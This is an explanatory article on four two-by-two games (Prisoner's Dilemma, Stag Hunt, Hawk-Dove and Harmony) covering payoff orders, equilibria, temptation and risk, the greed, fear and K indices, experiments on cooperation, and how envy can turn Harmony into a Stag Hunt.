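# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and Harmony: how the payoffs set self-interest against mutual benefit

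## How the four games are written down and told apart

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and Harmony are games in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In each game, two players either cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do, and their choices determine what both players get. In all four games, two cooperators do better than two defectors. The games differ in whether a player who cares only about their own result has a reason to defect anyway.

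Economists, psychologists, political scientists and biologists use these games as simplified models of cooperation and conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most famous. A 2025 Google Scholar search for its name returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025).

### The payoff table

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In experiments, payoffs are usually money or points that are exchanged for money. Game theorists write a two-player game as a table in which one player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column. The cell where the chosen row and column meet lists Row's payoff, then Column's.

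| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The letters are used for all four games, but the names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma and fit the others loosely. In a Stag Hunt, for example, T is smaller than R, so a player has no temptation to defect on a cooperator.

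All four games are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same four payoffs and could trade places without changing the game, so it is enough to work out what Row should do.

A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If R is 10 and T is 12, for instance, the best response to a cooperator is to defect. The other player can only cooperate or defect, so two comparisons determine a player's best responses. Comparing T with R gives the best response to a cooperator, and comparing P with S gives the best response to a defector.

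### Two questions, four games

In all four games, R is greater than P, so mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. Which of the four a game is depends on whether T is greater than R and whether P is greater than S.

- Prisoner's Dilemma (yes to both): T > R > P > S
- Stag Hunt (only P is above S): R > T > P > S
- Hawk-Dove (only T is above R): T > R > S > P
- Harmony (no to both): R > T and S > P

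In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, Aydogmus (2026) sorts the games by the same two comparisons and interprets the first as the temptation to defect and the second as the risk of cooperating.

Requiring R > P excludes fewer games than it seems to, because "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels and can be swapped. For example, *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists Deadlock with the order T > P > R > S. Defecting is always better in Deadlock, and both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so self-interest doesn't work against mutual benefit. Swapping the labels changes the order to S > R > P > T. The answer to both questions is then no, so the game belongs with Harmony.

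The four tables below are the standard examples from here on. In all of them, R is 10 and P is 5, and only T and S change.

| Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 12, S = 3) | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **Row defects** | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

| Stag Hunt (T = 8, S = 3) | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
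| **Row defects** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

| Hawk-Dove (T = 12, S = 7) | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Row defects** | 12, 7 | 5, 5 |

| Harmony (T = 8, S = 7) | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 10, 10 | 7, 8 |
| **Row defects** | 8, 7 | 5, 5 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma ranks its payoffs T > R > P > S. Kuper-Smith and Korn (2025), in *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, describe two of the other games as a Prisoner's Dilemma with one pair of payoffs swapped. Swapping the top two gives the Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S), and swapping the bottom two gives Hawk-Dove (T > R > S > P). Making both swaps gives Harmony (R > T > S > P). Bruns (2018) likewise moves from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt and then to a game without conflict, and notes that Hawk-Dove can turn into that game too.

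Each swap exchanges the ranks of two payoffs, not their values. In the tables above, R stays at 10 and P at 5. The top swap lowers T from 12 to 8, which puts it below R, and the bottom swap raises S from 3 to 7, which puts it above P. T is always 2 away from R and S is always 2 away from P, so the four tables differ only in the direction of these gaps.

### Dominant actions and equilibria

An action is dominant when it is the best response whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, defecting is dominant because it pays 12 rather than 10 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 3 against a defector. In the Harmony table, cooperating is dominant because it pays 10 rather than 8 against a cooperator and 7 rather than 5 against a defector. The Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove have no dominant action. A Stag Hunt player does best to match the other player's action, and a Hawk-Dove player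 does best to choose the opposite one.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt table, since a player who switches alone drops from 10 to 8. The definition doesn't require a good outcome. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, since a player who switches alone drops from 5 to 3, even though both players would get 10 from mutual cooperation.

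Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021), in *Classification by decomposition*, prove when each cell of a symmetric table is an equilibrium. In the letters used here, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if and only if R ≥ T, and mutual defection is an equilibrium if and only if P ≥ S. The two cells in which one player cooperates and the other defects are equilibria if and only if T ≥ R and S ≥ P.

Players can also choose at random. In a mixed equilibrium, each player picks each action with some probability, and again neither gains by changing alone. Suppose both players in the Hawk-Dove table toss a coin. Against a coin-tosser, cooperating yields 10 or 7 with equal chance, and defecting yields 12 or 5. Both actions average 8.5, so neither player can do better than tossing the coin. The same holds in the Stag Hunt table, where both actions average 6.5.

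| Game | Equilibria without chance | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | both defect | none |
| Stag Hunt | both cooperate; both defect | each cooperates with probability 1/2 |
| Hawk-Dove | Row cooperates and Column defects; the reverse | each cooperates with probability 1/2 |
| Harmony | both cooperate | none |

*Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2012) gives the same list for the four games in general, except for the value of 1/2, which is specific to these tables. A player with a dominant action won't mix, because putting any probability on the other action lowers their expected payoff.

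The middle column of the table depends only on the order of the payoffs, but the mixed equilibria also depend on how large the payoffs are. If T in the Hawk-Dove table rises from 12 to 14, the game is still a Hawk-Dove with the same two unequal equilibria, but the probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium falls from a half to a third.

### The plane of games

With R and P fixed, T and S determine the game, so each game is a point on a plane with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical. The lines T = 10 and S = 5 divide the plane into four regions, one for each type of game.

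| | T below 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **S above 5** | Harmony, at (8, 7) | Hawk-Dove, at (12, 7) |
| **S below 5** | Stag Hunt, at (8, 3) | Prisoner's Dilemma, at (12, 3) |

Plotted as points, the example tables form the corners of a small square around (10, 5). From the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving left across the vertical line leads to the Stag Hunt, and moving up across the horizontal line leads to Hawk-Dove.

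Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, used this plane for an experiment in which the same people played all four kinds of game. They too set R at 10 and P at 5. T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, with eleven values each, making 121 games.

Other authors draw the plane with different values of R and P. Antonioni and Tomassini set R at 1 and P at 0, while Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno (2018), in *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games*, set R at 2 and P at 1. The choice doesn't affect the equilibria, because adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every best response unchanged. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma at (12, 3) is the same game as the one at (1.4, −0.4) on Antonioni and Tomassini's plane and at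 (2.4, 0.6) on that of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues.

### Other names and stricter or looser definitions

Most of these games have several names in the literature. Hawk-Dove is also called Chicken or Snowdrift, and all three names refer to the order T > R > S > P. The Stag Hunt is also called the assurance game, as in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026). Some writers call it a game of trust, which can be confused with the "trust game", a different game in which one player moves after the other. Aydogmus calls Harmony the Invisible Hand, and Bruns calls it Concord or No Conflict. The actions also have names specific to each game. Stag and dove both mean cooperating, and hare and hawk both mean defecting.

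Definitions of the games vary more than their names do, and the Stag Hunt's varies most. The strict version requires R > T > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that R be the largest payoff and S the smallest, so T can be above, below or equal to P. Its own example has R = 4, S = 0 and both T and P equal to 3, assuming that a hare hunter catches the same amount whatever the partner does. If two hare hunters competed, T would be above P, and if they helped each other, T would be below P. Lowering T from 8 to 4 in this report's example table doesn't change the best responses or the two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, but a defector now prefers the other player to defect too.

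The definition of Harmony varies in a similar way. Antonioni and Tomassini accept both R > T > S > P, the order in the example table, and R > S > T > P. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* allows only the second. Cooperation is the dominant strategy under either order.

The two questions often leave the full ranking of the payoffs open. With R above P, four different payoffs can be ranked in twelve ways. Only one ranking is a Prisoner's Dilemma, while three share the best responses of Hawk-Dove, three those of the Stag Hunt and five those of Harmony. *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* maps all twelve on the plane and names seven. Leader (T > S > R > P) and the Battle of the Sexes (S > T > R > P) lie above Hawk-Dove, where S exceeds R. The best response in both is still to do the opposite of the other player, but both players now prefer either mismatch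 to mutual cooperation, so "cooperate" is no longer a sensible name for the action. Keeping S below R and T above P, as in the four example tables, excludes these cases.

Some authors add a condition on the sizes of the payoffs. Peña and colleagues study only games in which 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes includes a nearly identical condition. Without it, two players may be able to do better than by always cooperating. For example, if T were 20 in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, two players who each independently cooperated with probability 0.8 would average 10.28 apiece, slightly more than the 10 they would get by always cooperating. All four example tables satisfy the condition, though Hawk-Dove does so narrowly, with 2R = 20 and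 T + S = 19.

### Games on the borders

When T equals R, or P equals S, the game is on a dividing line and belongs to none of the four. In the grid that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues used, 21 of the 121 games are on these lines. They kept these games in the experiment and checked that removing them did not change the results.

The conditions that Böörs and colleagues prove also apply on the borders, where a game has the pure-strategy equilibria of both its neighbours. On the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, with T = 12 and S = 5, mutual defection is an equilibrium, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One player cooperating while the other defects is also an equilibrium, as in Hawk-Dove, because the lone cooperator would still get 5 after switching. At the centre, where T = 10 and S = 5, neither player's choice affects their own payoff, so all four cells are equilibria.

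A game with one such tie can have an equilibrium other than mutual defection, in the sense that neither player can gain by switching. The case just given is one example. Another is T = R = 10 with S = 3, where mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls games with one such tie "weak" Prisoner's Dilemmas and is wrong to say that mutual defection remains their only equilibrium in this sense. It is right that defecting never gives a lower payoff than cooperating in these games and sometimes gives a higher one.

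The table that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 as Hawk-Dove is not always a Hawk-Dove in the present sense. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* points out that it has the order T > R > S > P only if the loss from a fight is greater than the value of the prize. If the prize is worth more, the table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the two are equal, then P equals S and the game is on the border between Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

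### The larger catalogue

The four games are among the two-by-two games that Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified in 1966, in which each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 576 tables. Many of these are the same game with the players or actions renamed, so only 78 are distinct. The twelve symmetric ones are the twelve orders counted above. Allowing ties brings the total to 726, according to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025).

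Rapoport and Guyer sorted their 78 games into ten categories by properties such as dominance and the number of equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma was the only game in the category for games with a single, stable equilibrium that is worse for both players than another outcome.

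## Temptation and risk: the two incentives that can oppose cooperation

Temptation is T − R, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Risk is P − S, the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Either can be negative, and the combination of signs determines which of the four games is being played. A player chooses without knowing what the other will do, so how much each incentive matters depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate.

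### The gain from defecting

Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then pays R with probability q and S with probability 1 − q, which averages qR + (1 − q)S. Defecting averages qT + (1 − q)P. The difference between the two averages is what the player gains by defecting:

gain from defecting = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

If the gain is positive, defecting has the higher average payoff, and if it is negative, cooperating does. The gain is an average of temptation and risk, weighted by how likely each is to apply. It equals the risk when the other player is certain to defect (q = 0) and the temptation when the other player is certain to cooperate (q = 1). Between these two points, a graph of the gain against q is a straight line.

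The calculation assumes that players care only about their average payoff. If the payoffs are money, such a player is indifferent between a certain 5 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing.

| Example table | Temptation (T − R) | Risk (P − S) | Gain if q = 0.2 | Gain if q = 0.5 | Gain if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt | −2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Hawk-Dove | 2 | −2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
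| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In Harmony, temptation and risk are both negative, so every average of them is negative and cooperating always gives the higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both are positive, so defecting always gives the higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt, only risk is positive. The gain from defecting starts above zero and falls below it as q rises, so a player should cooperate only if the other is likely enough to cooperate. In Hawk-Dove, only temptation is positive. The gain starts below zero and rises above it as q rises, so a player should cooperate only if the other is likely enough to defect.

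The Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove therefore each have a break-even probability, q*, at which both actions pay the same on average. Setting the gain to zero and solving for q gives

q* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

This is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 for the Stag Hunt table and −2 / (−2 − 2) = 0.5 for the Hawk-Dove table. A player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, say 80%, should cooperate in the Stag Hunt but defect in Hawk-Dove. Below 50%, the player should do the opposite in each game.

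The break-even point moves when the payoffs change, even if their order stays the same. If T in the Stag Hunt table rises from 8 to 9, a player who defects on a cooperator gives up 1 instead of 2, and q* rises to 2/3. Lowering S from 3 to 1 doubles the risk and also raises q* to 2/3. In Hawk-Dove, a higher T lowers q*, so a player needs to be more confident that the other will defect for cooperating to be the better choice.

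In both games, q* is also the probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium. Players will randomise only if both actions give them the same expected payoff, which happens only if the other player cooperates with probability q*. In a Stag Hunt, q* also determines which action is risk dominant, meaning which has the higher expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect.

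In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the size of the gain from defecting doesn't change the best response, because defecting gives a higher payoff at every q. The size can still matter to someone who has another reason to cooperate, such as concern for the other player. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that a person who weighs their own payoff against other considerations has more reason to defect as either T − R or P − S grows.

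### What self-interest costs

An equilibrium can leave both players, only one, or neither worse off than mutual cooperation. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives two ways to measure the loss in total payoff in two-by-two games, both of which divide the highest possible total by an equilibrium total. The price of anarchy uses the equilibrium with the lowest total, and the price of stability uses the one with the highest. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium used reaches the highest possible total.

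In all four example tables the highest possible total is 20, from mutual cooperation.

| Example table | Payoffs in equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 10 each | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 each; 5 each; 6.5 each (mixed) | 2 | 1 |
| Hawk-Dove | 12 and 7; 8.5 each (mixed) | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 each | 2 | 2 |

The Stag Hunt can turn out as badly as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with both players getting 5 instead of 10, so the two games have the same price of anarchy. But no equilibrium avoids this loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, so two players who expect it of each other both get 10.

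Hawk-Dove has the smallest total loss of the three games, but the players don't share it equally. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 more than from mutual cooperation and the cooperator gets 3 less. In the mixed equilibrium, both players have the same expected payoff, but their combined expected payoff is lower than when only one defects, because they sometimes both defect.

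These ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma received an extra 10 whatever they did, the price of anarchy would fall from 2 to 1.33, but their choices would not change. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing the example tables, which have the same R and P, but not for comparing games on different scales.

In a social dilemma, people who pursue their own interests produce a worse result for the group. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the term to any game whose price of anarchy is above 1. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines it as a game in which R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and at least one of temptation and risk is positive. Both definitions include the example tables for the Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's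 Dilemma and exclude the one for Harmony. The two definitions can classify a game differently when 2R is less than T + S.

### When mutual cooperation is not the best joint result

If one of two cooperators switches to defecting, the defector gains T − R and the other player loses R − S. The condition 2R > T + S means the loss is larger than the gain, so the switch lowers their combined payoff. The defector gains 2 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove tables, while the cooperator loses 7 in the first and 3 in the second. If S is below R, a game without temptation meets the condition, because defecting on a cooperator makes both players worse off.

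Gächter and colleagues attribute the condition to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who added it in 1965 to the usual order of payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Raising T from 12 to 20 in the Prisoner's Dilemma table breaks the condition. Defecting is still dominant, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But a cooperator and a defector now get 23 between them, compared with 20 for two cooperators. Players could average 11.5 each by taking turns defecting if they meet repeatedly, or by tossing a coin to decide who defects if they meet once. If they randomised separately, they would average at most about 10.28 each.

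In a single game, self-interest would undo the coin-toss agreement, because the player chosen to cooperate would get 3 by keeping to it and 5 by defecting. A similar agreement would hold in Hawk-Dove. If T is 14 in the Hawk-Dove table, the player chosen to cooperate gets 7 by keeping to the agreement but only 5 by breaking it. The unequal equilibria then give the highest possible total, 21, and the remaining conflict is over who gets the 14.

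Writers disagree about whether a game that fails the condition should still count as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The forum post *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it shouldn't and suggests the name "Too Many Cooks". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but calls a Prisoner's Dilemma "pure" only if players can't both do better than mutual cooperation by randomising their moves independently. In a symmetric game, that requires 2R to be at least T + S.

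A similar condition is that T + S is greater than 2P, so that one cooperator produces a higher total payoff than two defectors. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) requires this in its model of cooperation among organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a game meets both conditions, each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating.

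Its example is an exchange of caps between Bill and Rose, who each prefer the colour of the other's cap. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 2 and the other's at 7. They get 2 each if both keep their caps and 7 each if they swap. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other has both caps, worth 9. Adding 3 to every payoff gives the Prisoner's Dilemma table, with P = 5, R = 10, S = 3 and T = 12.

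Temptation and risk are equal in that table because a player who gives away a cap loses 2 whether or not the other player gives one in return. The cap is worth 7 to the person who receives it, so each gift adds 5 to the total, which is 10 with no gifts, 15 with one and 20 with two.

### Greed, fear and the K-index

Much of the literature calls temptation "greed" and risk "fear". *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game* (Coombs, 1973) described the Prisoner's Dilemma as a conflict within one person, between a risk and an inducement to accept it, and suggested that these could sometimes be interpreted as fear and greed. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied learning in the Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2002. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) describes the problem in the same three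 games as greed without fear in Hawk-Dove, fear without greed in the Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An aside by Kitts and colleagues swaps the descriptions of Hawk-Dove and the Stag Hunt, which contradicts their own definitions.

To compare Prisoner's Dilemmas with different stakes, researchers often divide these differences by T − S, the distance between the highest and lowest payoffs. They do the same with R − P, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. This gives three indices:

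- Normalised greed = (T − R) / (T − S)
- Normalised fear = (P − S) / (T − S)
- K = (R − P) / (T − S)

K is the "index of cooperation" that Rapoport (1967) discussed in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*. A higher K is meant to indicate that a game will produce more cooperation.

The three indices always add up to one, because the three differences add up to T − S, the number each is divided by. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, the step from S to P is 2, from P to R is 5 and from R to T is 2, for a total of 9. Fear is therefore 2/9, K is 5/9 and greed is 2/9.

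Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, T and S are not both the extreme payoffs, so the indices are harder to interpret. In the Stag Hunt table, T − S is only 5, so K is 1, its supposed maximum, even though cooperating is risky. In *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024) define greed and fear by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs instead. By that measure, the Stag Hunt table has a greed of −2/7 and a fear of 2/7, and the Hawk-Dove table has a greed of 2/7 and a fear of −2/7.

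Other researchers divide temptation and risk by R − P, which gives 2/5 for each in the Prisoner's Dilemma table. Some experimenters use percentage versions called TEMPT, RISK and EFF, which divide each difference by a single payoff.

### Why the same K can hide different problems

K depends on the sum of greed and fear but not on how that sum is divided between them. Ng, Au and Lai (2024), in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas*, illustrate this with two Prisoner's Dilemmas that have the same K but swap the values of greed and fear.

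| | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 35 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Game B | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Defecting is dominant in both games, but as q rises from 0 to 1, the gain from defecting falls from 20 to 5 in Game A and rises from 5 to 20 in Game B. A player willing to give up at most 10 to cooperate would therefore cooperate with a likely cooperator in Game A and with a likely defector in Game B. Reassuring players that the other is likely to cooperate should encourage cooperation in Game A, but it makes defecting more profitable in Game B.

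Ng and colleagues tested this idea with 146 students in Hong Kong, who played versions of the game for groups of three to six people. K was 0.4 in all 20 games. Half the games had high fear and very low greed, and the other half had the reverse. The students cooperated in 24.8% of their choices in the high-fear games and 12.9% in the high-greed games. When they expected high cooperation from the rest of their group, they cooperated more in the high-fear games, but when they expected little, they cooperated more in the high-greed games.

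Mutual cooperation also had a higher payoff in the high-fear games, so the overall difference doesn't show that greed deters people from cooperating more than fear does. In one pair of games with the same T and S, the payoff was 502 in the high-fear game and 278 in the high-greed game. The reversal with expectations is stronger evidence that the division between greed and fear matters, because the formula for the gain from defecting predicts it. But the students reported their own expectations, which may have been influenced by what they had already decided to do.

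Greed and fear can also affect cooperation differently even when players don't respond to them differently. Kitts and colleagues simulated agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid and copied whichever neighbour scored highest. The researchers held R − P constant and varied greed and fear separately. The two had different effects on how much cooperation survived, and each one's effect depended on the level of the other, so K alone could not predict the result.

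No single index predicts human cooperation well. Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes* that the many indices in use reduce to six basic families, and that several are the same measure under different names. In their meta-analysis of 280 results, the indices they tested explained between 0% and 7.57% of the variation in cooperation. Measures of the incentive to cooperate had the most consistently strong relationship with cooperation.

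### Payoff differences are not emotions

The greed and fear indices contain only payoffs, and Kitts and colleagues say explicitly that they use the two words for differences between payoffs, not for any thought or feeling. When someone defects in a game with high greed, the choice alone doesn't reveal why. They may want the largest payoff, expect the other player to want it, or have misread the table.

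A game's label may not match the emotion its players feel, as a dispute about sex differences shows. The sociologist Brent Simpson proposed in 2003 that men defect out of greed and women out of fear, and designed a "Greed Dilemma" and a "Fear Dilemma" to test this. The results supported only the part about greed. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005) argues that the Fear Dilemma may not have involved any fear, because it lacked a real risk of exploitation.

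The formula for the gain from defecting shows how that could happen. In a symmetric game with risk but no temptation, the other player has nothing to gain by defecting on a cooperator. A player who realizes this may think cooperation very likely, so P − S has little weight in their decision, however large it is. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* therefore introduced an asymmetric game, the "Fear-of-Greed Dilemma", which restored the risk of exploitation. Experiments with it supported the hypothesis about fear, and players' expectations about their partners helped to explain the difference between men and women.

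## Harmony: no conflict on paper

In Harmony, temptation and risk are both negative, so cooperating is dominant. A player who wants the highest payoff can cooperate without guessing what the other will do, and two such players reach mutual cooperation, the game's only equilibrium.

Mutual cooperation is also the best joint result if S is below R, as in the example table, because both players then get the largest payoff in the game. If S rose from 7 to 13, cooperating would still be dominant, but a cooperator and a defector would together get 21, more than the 20 that two cooperators get.

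### Why anyone studies it

Theorists often say little about Harmony. Antonioni and Tomassini simulated all four games on social networks, but they included Harmony only to complete the payoff plane, since it poses no dilemma.

Experimenters can use Harmony to test whether people follow their own payoffs. Someone who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up money, perhaps out of kindness or because they misread the table. In Harmony, defecting lowers both players' payoffs, so self-interest and kindness are both reasons to cooperate. A player who defects either wants something else or has made a mistake. In the Barcelona experiment by Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, people cooperated in 80% of their Harmony choices and defected in the rest.

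### Who comes out ahead

In Harmony, either S or T can be larger, so a player who defects on a cooperator can score lower or higher than the cooperator. The table below shows what happens to the defector in three Harmony games with R = 10 and P = 5.

| Game | Defector gets | Cooperator gets | Defector's loss compared with cooperating | Defector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 7, S = 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
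| T = 8, S = 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| T = 9, S = 6 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

In Harmony, a player who defects against a cooperator loses money but still finishes ahead if S is below T, because the cooperator loses more. If S is above T, the defector also falls behind. A player who wants to beat the other therefore has a reason to defect only when S is below T. The largest group in Barcelona, which Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues named "Envious", cooperated in Harmony only where S was at least as large as T.

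A defector can outscore every partner and still do worse than the cooperators if the group is large enough. Suppose everyone in a group plays the game with T = 9 and S = 6 once with everyone else, and only one of them defects. The defector averages 9. In a group of three, each cooperator plays the defector and the other cooperator, and averages 8. In a group of five, the cooperators also average 9, and in larger groups they average more than the defector. If people copy whoever scores highest, defecting can spread in a very small group but not in a large one.

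### How envy changes the game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who care about the gap between payoffs as well as their own payoff. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the player's utility, meaning how much they value the outcome overall, is

utility = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

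A player's utility is their own payoff, minus α for every unit they are behind the other player or β for every unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

The α term represents envy. A player who is behind will give up one unit if this makes the other player lose at least (1 + α)/α units, which is 2 units when α is 1 and 1.25 units when α is 4.

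In a Harmony game where S is below T, mutual cooperation and mutual defection give both players the same payoff, so the utilities are still R and P. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T − S more than the cooperator and has a utility of T − β(T − S). This is at most T, which is less than R, so the best response to a cooperator is still to cooperate.

A player who cooperates with a defector is behind by T − S and gets a utility of S − α(T − S). Defecting is the better response to a defector if this is less than P, which happens when

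α > (S − P) / (T − S)

The numerator is the money the player gives up by defecting on a defector, and the denominator is the gap defecting closes. Above this threshold, the best response is to match the other player's action, so envy turns Harmony into a Stag Hunt.

| | T = 8, S = 7 | T = 9, S = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up (S − P) | 2 | 1 |
| Gap closed (T − S) | 1 | 3 |
| α must be above | 2 | 1/3 |
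| Utility of cooperating with a defector if α = 1 | 6 | 3 |

For a player with an α of 1, cooperation is still the dominant strategy when T = 8 and S = 7, because cooperating against a defector is worth 6 to that player, more than the 5 from mutual defection. When T = 9 and S = 6, the same player prefers to defect against a defector.

We can estimate how many people might pass each threshold from the values of α that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. They chose these values to fit results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They gave 30% of people an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. With these values, 10% would face a Stag Hunt when T = 8 and S = 7, and 70% would when T = 9 and S = 6. The percentages are rough because the values come from a different game and Fehr and Schmidt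 did not estimate α for each person.

An envious player has a reason to defect only if they doubt that the other will cooperate. With α = 1 and β = 0, the break-even probability in the game with T = 9 and S = 6 is 2/3, so the player should cooperate if they think the other is more likely than that to cooperate.

A player will defect on someone who is sure to cooperate only if they like being ahead, which means a negative β, and value the lead more than the money it costs them. This requires β to be below −1/3 in the game with T = 9 and S = 6, and below −2 in the example table. Such a player is tempted to defect, so for them the game is a Hawk-Dove, or a Prisoner's Dilemma if their envy is also above the threshold. Fehr and Schmidt write that people with a negative β clearly exist, but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in their study. That reasoning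 does not carry over to Harmony.

### A Harmony game from 1960

J. Sayer Minas, Alvin Scodel and colleagues published an experiment in 1960 that included a Harmony game with R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that revisits their work, reports that at least one player defected in 72% of plays. Players therefore defected in between 36% and 72% of their individual choices, although defecting always earned them one point less than cooperating. Minas and colleagues concluded that players were partly trying to maximise the difference between the two scores.

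The essay explains the result with the same envy term as Fehr and Schmidt. The threshold for α in this game is (1 − 0)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. In the essay's model of a large population, strategies spread if they do well after subtracting the penalty for being behind. If α is below 1/2, cooperation takes over from any starting mix. If α is higher, cooperation takes over only if the share of cooperators starts above 1 − 1/(2α). When α is 1, for example, more than half the population must already be cooperating, or defection spreads.

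This model fits only part of the essay's interpretation. The essay also suggests that some players preferred getting 3 points while the other player got 1 over getting 4 points each. That preference requires a liking for being ahead. A dislike of being behind can't produce it, because neither player is behind when both have 4.

The figure of 72% is also weak evidence for either motive, because at least one player would have defected in 75% of plays if both had chosen by coin toss. The essay acknowledges that early experiments did not routinely check whether participants understood the game or paid attention, but it follows Minas and colleagues in treating the defections as mostly deliberate.

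The essay also applies its argument to treaties. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two reactors and steps towards normal relations. The essay attributes the agreement's collapse partly to concern about relative position, but it also reports that North Korea's government came to see nuclear weapons as central to its survival. If so, keeping the agreement may never have been in the government's interest, and the game would not have been Harmony.

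### The Maximizing Difference Game

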